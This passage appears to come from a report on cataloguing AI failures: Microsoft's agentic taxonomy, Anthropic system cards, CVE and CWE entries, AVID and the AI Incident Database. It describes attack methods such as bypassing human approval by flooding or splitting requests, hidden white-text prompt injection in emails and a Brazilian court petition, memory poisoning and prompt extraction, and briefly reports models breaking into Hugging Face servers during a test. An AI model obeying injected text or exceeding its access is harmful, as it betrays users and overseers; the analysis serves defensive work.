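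Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives four reasons. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had gone into production. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools, and software related to it had received 99 entries in the CVE catalogue in 2025. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, had spread quickly after its launch in January 2026, and an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. The red team also had another year of its own tests to draw on.

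The new version adds seven categories. An attacker can plant instructions in a third-party plugin or tool description, or exploit the way MCP and similar protocols treat connected servers as trustworthy. In a third category, one agent lies to another about its identity or permissions. In a fourth, agents that read screens follow text too small for a person to notice. An attacker can also redirect an agent's goal while appearing to help with the task, or introduce material early in a session that biases decisions many steps later. The last category covers agents that reveal their tools and internal rules. Testers could often get this information just by asking, and it made many of their most serious attacks possible.

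Microsoft now calls the first version "largely forward-looking", although the 2025 announcement had put Microsoft's own red-team findings first. The company also says a year of testing falsified some of the earlier predictions, but the 2026 announcement doesn't identify them, and it describes additions to the taxonomy but no removals. A team that has spent a year testing for the original categories would benefit from knowing which ones turned out not to matter.

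The announcement ranks failures by how often the testers exploited them. Testers got past requirements for human approval at "very high frequency", for instance by sending so many requests that users stopped reading them, or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Prompt injection through outside content and planting false memories were also frequent. The ranking can help others decide what to test first, but Microsoft gives neither counts nor the number of agents tested, so there is no baseline for checking next year whether the agents have improved.

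Changing the categories also creates work for anyone who keeps older findings. Microsoft introduced goal hijacking because its agent compromise category did not sufficiently separate how an attacker got in from what the attacker wanted to achieve. Someone would have to reread the findings filed under agent compromise to see which now belong elsewhere. The contract email could now be filed under either prompt injection or goal hijacking. The red team's older scheme, which uses separate fields, does not force that choice.

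### Bringing in outside testers

Microsoft's testers also know that they cannot judge everything themselves. They found that Phi-3.5's refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in its later training, to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues could not say whether this would hold for languages with less training data.

In July 2026, Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, partly to fill such gaps. Through it, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company gave money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack who can join its red-team operations. The gifts are modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the University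 of Washington's share as $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000.

The labs do not have to deliver anything in return. This protects their independence, but it also means they need not record findings in Microsoft's format, or look for findings at all. A separate agreement deals more directly with reuse. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced that the company would work with the center and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both US government bodies, on more reproducible adversarial tests, including shared datasets and workflows.

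### Are system cards easier to compare than they were?

Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey covers tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, as well as the 2023 event at DEF CON. The exercises differed in how they were run and in whether developers published examples. Some had a single round, while in others the early results determined what the testers tried next. Developers usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers but not what they had spent on experts. They often left out details of how they had repaired public models, so readers could not tell whether the problems had been fixed.

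Anthropic's 2026 cards allow a partial test of whether this has changed. The company releases its strongest model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, whereas organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Several outside groups take part in the testing. *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, describes how the security company Gray Swan tests whether prompt injection works on the models. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists sections of the November card on work by the independent evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

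Some of the figures come from secondhand summaries of the system cards. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that went through the 319-page card for Fable 5, quotes the results of attacks on the model as a coding assistant. Arms Cyber, a security company, reports how long the bounty testing lasted before release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) covers a later repair.

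| | Six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' survey | Anthropic's models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Experts, crowdworkers, visitors to an event, or language models | Gray Swan, METR, the UK AI Security Institute, teams of biology experts, bounty hunters |
| For how long | 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowdworkers; six to seven months in two expert exercises | More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing for Fable 5 |
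| Success rates | No common standard | 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding, against 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8 |
| What changed | Details often missing for public models | New instructions on the claude.ai website; later, a classifier against one jailbreak technique |
| What others can reuse | Examples from three exercises, including one dataset of 38,961 attacks | A prompt-injection benchmark with 19 scenarios, used on several models |

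Anthropic now publishes figures that readers can track from one model to the next. On the coding test, attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. In its June card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. The benchmark also allows comparisons between models, and Gray Swan, an outside company, maintains it with a government institute.

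The numbers still need careful reading. Gray Swan's attackers had up to 200 attempts in each coding scenario. If 0.41 per cent is the chance that a single attempt works, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of 200 works is

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 0.56

or 56 per cent. For Opus 4.8 it would be about 98.5 per cent. If 0.41 per cent is instead the share of scenarios in which the attacker ever got through, a persistent attacker would nearly always fail. Digital Applied quotes the rate and the number of attempts without settling which is meant, and the two readings would lead a company to very different decisions about letting the model work on untrusted code. Scores can also change when the model does not. Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading errors in the benchmark and corrected them, so anyone comparing an old result with a new one has to check that both use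 the corrected grading.

For some tests, it is hard to know what result would have been bad. In the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, experts worked with the model on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have crossed the threshold. In their list of questions for red-teamers, Feffer and colleagues ask for an acceptable level of risk to be set before the test begins.

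One question on the same list is what counts as success, and Fable 5 shows why it matters. Arms Cyber reports that bounty hunters tried more than 30 known jailbreak techniques before the release and that none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the safeguards in general. Soon after the launch, an outside hacker announced a jailbreak, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic did not consider it a real one. Both sides could be describing the same outputs accurately. A model with no universal jailbreak can still have many narrower ones, so a reader needs to know which kind the testers were looking for.

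The cards do describe some repairs. Anthropic found problems with Mythos 5, including some in child safety. It dealt with them largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions the model receives before a user writes anything, and planned to address them when training later models. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that safety instructions on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests. A company that builds its own product on the model without those instructions may not get the same protection. The results for OLMo at DEF CON similarly depended on how the organisers had configured its filter.

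Another repair came after outsiders found a jailbreak technique serious enough to prompt US export controls on the models. Poireault reports that when Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier, a separate filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This account of a repair is much clearer than most of those Feffer and colleagues found, but it covers only one technique.

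Anthropic's reporting has improved on several of the points that Feffer and colleagues raised, at least for prompt injection. But their complaint was about comparing exercises, and one developer's cards can't resolve that. OpenAI and Google would have to publish the same measures, for attackers with the same access and number of attempts. Even Anthropic's own cards report the bounty in hours, prompt injection in attempts and biology in estimated working days. Repeating the tests on Mythos would also require Anthropic's approval, because access is restricted.

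### Why developers hold back details

Developers withhold findings mainly because attackers could use them. Feffer and colleagues found that developers were especially reluctant to publish examples when the model was already public or the tests concerned national security. Anthropic considered the national-security findings from its tests of Claude 2 too sensitive to publish and began a pilot scheme for sharing them privately with those affected. Feffer and colleagues also mention that a complete set of results could overwhelm readers.

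These are good reasons to withhold a working jailbreak or a plan for modifying a virus, but much weaker reasons to leave out how many attempts the testers made, what they counted as a success or which version they tested. An attacker gains little from knowing that a method worked in 12 of 300 attempts if the method remains secret, but another developer can use the figure to judge how serious the problem is. Feffer and colleagues make the same point about reporting costs, which would help independent groups work out whether they could afford a similar exercise.

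They also want developers to list the important risks that their testers knowingly did not examine. This is a harder case because an attacker might use the list to decide what to try. But a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records could not otherwise find out that nobody had tested it for that use.

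## AVID and the catalogues of software vulnerabilities

Each developer decides what to put in its red-team reports, so readers can rarely look up one failure across several products. Security teams can do this for ordinary software because they share public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each vulnerability in a product a number and a short description. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, such as failing to separate commands from data. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is a formula for scoring severity from 0 to 10. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which republishes the CVE entries and adds severity scores and details of the affected products.

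NIST no longer does this for every entry. NIST (2026) acknowledges that it could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024, partly because submissions kept rising. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*, the agency announced in April 2026 that it would add detail only to entries that meet its criteria and label the rest "Not Scheduled". Docker, a software company, lists the three groups that still qualify: vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as defined by an executive order. A vulnerability in a newly popular AI agent may fall into none of these groups. The agent's users then have only the information provided by the organisation that assigned the CVE number.

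### How a CVE entry points to its class

In November 2026, an entry numbered CVE-2026-123653 appeared for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program that uses a language model. The entry names the faulty function, lists versions 2.0 to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as fixed, and classifies the flaw as CWE-1427. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines this class as covering products that build prompts from outside data without ensuring that the model can distinguish the data from the developer's instructions. People who run DeepSeek-Reasonix need only the CVE entry to learn that they should upgrade, but people building similar programs need the class because it describes a mistake they could make too.

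By November 2026, 29 CVE entries pointed to CWE-1427, but the entry for EchoLeak, the Copilot case, did not. Its class had changed from command injection to the general injection class in February 2026, according to a copy of its change history. This moved the entry further from CWE-1427, which is a subclass of command injection. Anyone who searches for CWE-1427 to study prompt injection will miss EchoLeak.

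This isn't necessarily an error. The guidance for CWE-1427 suggests that another class may fit better for jailbreaks and for prompts that draw on third-party sources the product should not have trusted, as happened with the email. The DeepSeek-Reasonix entry addresses this by listing a second class, for products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data.

Language models may not make the choice easier. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on how well these models assign CWE classes. The models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at naming its exact class, and they sometimes chose the right family of classes but the wrong class within it.

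### Why one flaw can have two severity scores

INCIBE's copy of the Copilot entry gives a severity of 9.3, but the copy kept by the security company Intruder gives 7.5. For the lower score, version 3.1 of CVSS adds two numbers:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. Intruder's copy records only a high loss of confidentiality, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The other four values describe how easy the attack is. This attack works over a network (0.85), is not complex (0.77), and requires neither privileges (0.85) nor user action (0.85), which gives about 3.9. The sum, rounded up, is 7.5, or "high".

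If the scorer also assumes that the attack affects more than the vulnerable component and lets the attacker alter some data, the standard's formula for such cases gives 9.3, or "critical". Two judgements about the same email could therefore explain the whole difference. The DeepSeek-Reasonix entry reduces some of this confusion because it includes the reasoning behind its scoring, but it still has scores of 5.3, 6.3 and 7.5 under different versions of CVSS.

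The formula works badly for jailbreaks. Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a weapon, and nobody's data leaks, changes or becomes unavailable. *C*, *I* and *A* are then all zero, and so is the score, however dangerous the instructions are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, welcome a separate scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners and then published. The scale covers only jailbreaks related to cyberattacks.

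### Reports and vulnerabilities in AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, is an attempt to catalogue AI failures in a similar way, including those that involve no attacker. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts demographic bias, poor-quality datasets and oversensitivity to small changes in the input as AI vulnerabilities, though none of these fits easily under the CVE definition.

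AVID has two kinds of record. A report documents one occurrence of a failure, with evidence, while a vulnerability describes a recurring failure mode, which one or more reports can support. The terms are confusing for people from software security, where a CVE "vulnerability" is a specific flaw in a specific product. AVID would file the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw as a report. When the database opened, Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1* likened its vulnerabilities to CVEs, but they seem closer to CWE classes.

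In December 2022, AVID (2022) published one of its earliest entries, a vulnerability for gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. Two reports support it. One used HONEST, which measures how often a model completes sentences with hurtful words. The other used WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various professions, and found that the model's choice of pronouns was significantly biased. The WinoBias report links to the model, the dataset and the evaluation, so another team can rerun the test.

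Neither test alone would show that the bias was more than a quirk of one dataset. The vulnerability record combines their results into a broader claim, that the model's completions reinforce negative social and professional stereotypes of women. That claim still covers only one model, so a developer who wants to know whether newer models have the same bias would have to run the tests again and, under this scheme, perhaps create another vulnerability record.

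### One record, field by field

A more recent report concerns CoreNLP, a set of language-processing tools from Stanford University. A malicious XML file could make the software follow references to outside material that it should have ignored. The table shows the main fields of the record published by AVID (2026).

| Field | Entry | Use to a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Improper handling of external references in XML, CVE-2022-0198 | Finding the same flaw in other catalogues |
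| Reason for inclusion | AI pipelines use the library, so its flaws can affect AI systems | Deciding whether the record is relevant |
| References | National Vulnerability Database, a bounty site and a change to the code | Checking the evidence and the repair |
| Developer, deployer and artefact | stanfordnlp for both, and CoreNLP | Checking whether a product contains the software |
| AVID categories | Security, software vulnerability, deployment stage | Finding similar records in AVID |
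| CVSS | 6.1, medium, with a high loss of confidentiality | Deciding how soon to act |
| CWE | CWE-611, the class for this XML mistake | Finding other software with the same mistake |
| Report type | Advisory | Judging the strength of the evidence |
| Credits | Blank | None |
| Date reported | 13 January 2022 | Placing the flaw in time |

The record is easy to search and connects to the older catalogues, but it doesn't list the affected versions of CoreNLP, so readers have to follow the links to find out whether their copy is safe. The version number it does include, 0.3.3, seems to refer to AVID's own format. The finder's name is also missing, although one of the links leads to a bounty site.

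The record also has nothing to do with how a model behaves. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) separates flaws in the AI supply chain from adversarial attacks on AI, and this one clearly belongs to the supply chain. Another AVID report covers a 2022 flaw in GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and manage code. Its severity is 9.9, far above that of the CoreNLP flaw. Such bugs can harm almost any software company, including those that build AI. Including them makes the database more complete, but it also makes it harder to find the failures that aren't in the CVE list.

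### The 2026 rebuild

In 2026, AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, meaning generative models and the tools, applications and agents around them. It kept its older records as "legacy entries". In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports, many of which came from existing catalogues or automated scanners. The reports include CVE entries for AI software, flaws in the agent framework OpenClaw, and jailbreaks from 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla founded. A few came from companies such as Wiz and Mindgard.

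AVID's software can also import MITRE ATLAS case studies and results from two testing tools, garak and Inspect. Another function uses an AI agent to turn a web page into a report ready to submit. This should bring in more reports, because early contributors had complained about the long form. But the agent can't supply the number of attempts or the model version if the page doesn't include them.

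AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types by the amount of quantitative evidence. An Issue relies on one or a few samples, and an Advisory relies on several incidents. A Measurement has data and a metric, and a Detection is a Measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test. The two reports on gender bias are Detections. The imported CVE entries are Advisories, even when the record documents a single bug, as it does for CoreNLP.

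The entry most like the inbox example concerns Google's Gemini. iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* describes how a researcher hid white text on a white background in an email. When the user asked Gemini for a summary, it displayed a fake security warning. 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the severity as medium. AVID has a report with the same title and classifies it as an Issue, the report type with the least evidence. A company would want both the severity rating, which indicates how bad the outcome is, and the report type, which indicates how sure anyone can be that it will happen again.

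The number of AVID reports is a poor measure of how many failures exist. In the database's list from around March 2026, 88 reports come from running garak on one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. There is a separate report for each garak probe, which is a set of test prompts for one kind of attack. All 88 reports are classified as Measurements, a type that does not establish that a result crossed a threshold. The list could therefore include both a probe that the model mostly withstood and one that it failed badly.

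### Why AVID stopped adding vulnerabilities

AVID has also stopped publishing new vulnerability records. Majumdar explains that people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and that AVID first wants to work with other organisations on a standard definition. According to the list from around March, AVID had published none under the rebuilt scheme, and it does not appear to have resumed since.

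Of the 88 scanner reports on Kimi, 15 cover instructions disguised in different encodings, including Morse code, Braille and Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits. The same 15 probes appear in the reports for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and 11 of them in those for a model from Mistral. If all three models obey disguised instructions for the same reason, AVID could describe that reason in a single vulnerability record and link it to all 41 reports. If Morse code works for a different reason from Base64, two records would be better. At present, anyone who wants to know whether the reports share a cause has to read all 41 and work it out.

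Jailbreaks pose a similar problem because AVID lists them under the nicknames of the tricks. "Story Teller", "Screenplay Deception" and "Show Character Role-Playing" sound like three ways to present a request as fiction. They may exploit the same weakness, but readers can't tell from the titles.

AVID began with 13 vulnerabilities and only 5 reports, so it had more general claims than evidence. The halt on new vulnerabilities has reversed this. AVID has good reason to collect evidence first, since a report stays useful whatever definition people choose, while a badly defined failure mode may have to be split and its reports refiled. Microsoft had this problem when it separated goal hijacking from agent compromise. But AVID published vulnerabilities under a working definition in 2022, and it could have marked new ones as provisional instead of waiting for the whole field to agree, which may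 take years.

AVID's new taxonomy library makes up for some of this. Originally, every record had to fit AVID's own categories, which cover security, ethics and performance as well as stages of development. Now, according to AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, those categories are one scheme among several. Organisations can add their own schemes in MISP, a format that security teams use to exchange information about threats. A security engineer can sort the reports by CVSS score and a policy team can sort them by regulatory category, without rewriting the evidence.

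However, reports in the same category may not share a failure mode. The category "group fairness" could include both the gender-bias tests and a test of how a model treats older job applicants. The vulnerability record for bert-base-uncased is more specific, and a reader can check whether its two reports support it.

### Techniques in ATLAS and weaknesses in RAND's scheme

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue Microsoft's testers use for technique names, lists deliberate attacks on AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. Defenders can use it to plan tests, but it is less useful for unintended failures, and AVID gives this as a reason it exists. AVID also aims to record reproducible details about specific models and datasets, whereas incident databases concentrate on failures of deployed systems.

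In July 2026, RAND, a US research institute, published *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, which sets out a scheme based on weaknesses instead of attacks. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of a generative AI system, from its training data to its user interface, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. They consider training data the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can plant a weakness that persists in every product built on the model. They also see a lot of exposure where outside text reaches the model, such as in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) and in systems that retrieve documents for it.

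A catalogue of techniques would list the contract email under prompt injection. An engineer using a scheme like RAND's would instead ask which part of the assistant let a stranger's email mix with the user's request. The second approach is more helpful for redesigning the assistant, and it can group attacks that look nothing alike. But RAND offers a set of classes without a collection of findings, so someone would still have to match the reports in AVID to those classes.

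Many of the 31 classes can be only partly patched, according to Alhajjar and colleagues. They arise from how models learn, so they can persist from one version to the next, and developers have to manage them with restrictions and monitoring. The CVE format doesn't suit such weaknesses well. The DeepSeek-Reasonix entry, for example, marks versions up to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as unaffected. If a new version of a model only lowered an attack's success rate from 20 to 2 per cent, neither label would be accurate, and the entry would need to give both rates and the test conditions. Alhajjar and colleagues call for clear criteria for cataloguing AI weaknesses. The lack of such criteria led AVID to halt its vulnerability records.

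### Should jailbreaks and prompt injections get CVE numbers?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to model behaviour. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and has its own red team, proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA believes the answer to both is almost always no. Any model is vulnerable to adversarial prompts, so a number for each model would only repeat that fact.

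According to NVIDIA, the flaw is usually in the surrounding software. In a SQL injection attack, the database runs its queries as designed, and the application is at fault for passing on untrusted input. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise only doing what it was trained to do. The comparison is imperfect because language models lack the protection that David C described for databases, so changing the application may not remove the flaw.

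NVIDIA allows one exception, for models whose training data someone deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor. A CVE number might help in that case because the resulting weights file is a distinct object that users can identify and stop using.

On the other side, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for standards for AI vulnerabilities within the CVE programme because the industry already trusts it. The practical argument is strong, since security teams organise their scanning and repairs around CVE numbers and can easily overlook a flaw without one. *No CVE, No Problem*, from Zafran, another security company, describes current CVE coverage of AI as only partial. It also explains that a number is hard to assign because the cause of a flaw may lie in the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools or the customer's setup.

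Many prompt injections that affect an application already have catalogue numbers, and the threshold for getting one can be fairly low. One of the 29 entries under CWE-1427 covers OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions to a logged-in user who asked in the right way. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3. It reports no leak of customer data, but says the hidden instructions could help someone write further attacks.

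Whether a flaw gets a CVE number also depends on who assigns the numbers. Many vendors are CVE numbering authorities and can assign numbers for their own products. OpenAI's policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and the company generally does not reserve numbers for problems on its own servers. Microsoft assigned a number to EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, even though Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers. GCVE's copy of the entry has only a dash where the affected version should be. A similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get a number under OpenAI's policy. Differences between the two companies' CVE counts would therefore reflect their policies as much as their products.

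The CVE programme has not settled when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. In October 2025, its AI working group presented a draft playbook on this question to the CVE Board (2025), with prompt injection as one of the topics. The group's view, close to NVIDIA's, was that most problems arise in applications and not in the models themselves. The board wanted more precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit. At the July 2026 forum, where the main subject was AI that finds bugs in ordinary software, participants reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme.

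That surge in AI-discovered bugs may leave little time for the question. Participants described tenfold increases in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and considered validation and triage the main bottleneck. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. The companies would have to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, assign a CWE class and check for duplicates. The pilot would not require them to assign numbers to jailbreaks of their own models.

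The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, is more willing to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. In January 2025, it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note on a jailbreak that used questions about a historical period. The center's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its policies but still answered it. The note has its own identifier but lists no CVE number.

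Three months later, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two methods that worked with almost identical wording on services from several companies, including one that affected eight services. The center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but took their spread as a sign of a systemic weakness. Its single note for all the vendors showed a pattern that separate entries for each product would have obscured.

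DeepSeek replied that the first method was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The note's status field lists the company as "Not Affected" by that method, although the description above it names DeepSeek among the affected services. Someone who searches only the status fields could conclude that DeepSeek's model had resisted the attack, when the company was disputing what to call it.

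Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that runs the center, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that the center can issue both CVE numbers and notes for AI flaws reported through the new FLARE-AI form. She does not say whether a jailbreak would qualify for a CVE number.

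## The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm and near harm, unlike the vulnerability catalogues, which include many weaknesses that have never hurt anyone. Sean McGregor, later lead author on the report about OLMo at DEF CON, began work on the database in 2018, and it opened to the public in November 2020.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) uses aviation as its model. Airlines and investigators pool their records of accidents and near-accidents, and McGregor partly credits this practice for the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He hoped people planning AI products would use the database in the same way. A manager designing a recommendation system for children could look up incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos. A team about to launch automatic translation on a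 social network could read about a user whom police arrested after software mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them".

### How reports become one incident

Anyone can submit a document to the database, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or social media post. The database stores it as a report, with the original title, author, date and full text. An editor then attaches the report to an existing incident number or creates a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the report as evidence and the incident as the database's own short account of the event. That account has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.

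Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, already had 18 reports in 2020. Keeping them all under one number preserves the disagreement over how much blame belongs to the technology and how much to the people. It also means a large number of reports mainly shows that an event attracted attention. In AVID, by contrast, several reports under one vulnerability are separate evidence that a failure recurs.

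Editors normally file a later lawsuit, recall or apology as another report under the incident's existing number. They may then correct the victim count or name a developer who was unknown at first. If new evidence undermines the claim that a video was AI-generated, they may reclassify the incident or remove it. Editors search the existing records to avoid giving the same event a second number, and since 2022 a similarity tool has also suggested the closest matches.

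At first, incidents had no titles, because accounts of them kept changing and the companies and charities behind the project would have struggled to agree on wording. They now have titles, which often use words like "reportedly" and "allegedly". The editors do not investigate the claims, so a title summarises what the sources allege or establish and is not a finding about the cause.

### Where a finding that harmed nobody belongs

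By 2022, the review queue contained many submissions about risks that had not yet led to a known event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three categories for the database:

- An incident is an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated.
- An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected.
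- A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident.

The main example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints in the Palestinian territories. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but none documented the system misidentifying a Palestinian. The reports could still enter the database as issues. Once somebody documented a misidentification, editors could create an incident and add further misidentifications by the same system as variants, without researching each one from the beginning.

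A red-team finding that harmed nobody can therefore enter the database, usually as an issue. Atherton and McGregor's guide presumes that neither a failure confined to testing nor a demonstration of an attack is an incident. The contract email sent to a dummy inbox would be an issue. EchoLeak seems to qualify as one too, because Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The database counts near harms as incidents, but the guide requires that something independent of the system prevented the harm. A real attack could therefore qualify if it failed only because the outgoing message bounced, but usually not if the assistant's own filter stopped the message. A test can also become an incident if its effects reach the outside world. In Incident 1604, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026.

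In practice, the database has included some safety tests as well as incidents. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched it for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Three of the 12 matching entries were reports of safety tests.

The guide describes how editors gather later evidence under an incident number and name the developer and the system there, but it describes no equivalent for issues. If two red teams report the same weakness in the same model, both reports can enter the database as issues, but no shared number connects them.

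### Events that are hard to index

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents to find out which ones caused editors the most trouble. It also examines two taxonomies. Annotators had used one, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), to classify harms in 214 of the incidents, and the other, Goals, Methods, and Failures, to classify technical causes in 188.

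Some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm were introduced, and hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family, which would enormously change the total number of incidents. They still have to give each incident a single date where they can. For example, incident 1592, a four-year campaign of deception against a Welsh teenager, is dated 13 July 2026.

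Other failures happen repeatedly. Crashes involving the same driver-assistance system may have different causes, but news reports often lack the technical details needed to tell those causes apart. One incident in the database covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. A chatbot with millions of users can repeat an error thousands of times without anyone reporting it.

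Some harms are visible only across a whole population. According to incident 348, YouTube recommended videos alleging election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify any one person harmed by a recommendation, but the combined effect could damage public debate.

The last difficulty is missing information, which affects almost any kind of incident. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts the editors lack from facts nobody can recover. A journalist rarely knows a model's version or settings, but the developer may. Even the developer may not know how a customer modified the system, or may not have logged the input. Causation is harder still to establish, because nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

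The two taxonomies handle this uncertainty differently. CSET refined its definitions and examples to make annotators more consistent, but disagreements remained, partly because people's backgrounds affect how they judge intangible harms. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy mark each cause as known or potential, quote the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. An editor can later change a cause from potential to known if better evidence appears. However, this taxonomy suits deepfake scams poorly because the software may have worked as its developer intended.

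Companies could supply some of the missing detail but have a strong reason not to. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the database's founder explains that a frank internal account of a harmful failure may end up as evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were pending. McGregor had expected companies and governments to build a network of linked databases, but that network has not appeared in the form he hoped for. He now advises governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have institutions and political support.

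### An instruction hidden in a court petition

Incident 1497 closely resembles the attack on the inbox assistant. Two lawyers in the Brazilian state of Pará hid an instruction in white text on a white background in a petition they filed with a labour court. According to *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), an article by the law firm Mintz, the instruction was for the court's AI to review the petition without challenging it, whatever other instructions the AI had received. The court discovered the text and fined the lawyers.

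The AI Incident Database entry gives the date as 13 May 2026 and names the tool as Galileu. It lists two Brazilian judicial bodies as developers and several courts as deployers. Among those harmed or nearly harmed, it lists the courts, defendants in labour cases and "judicial integrity". A developer of any tool that reads legal documents can learn from the entry that someone has used invisible text in a real case, and could add documents containing such text to the tool's regression tests.

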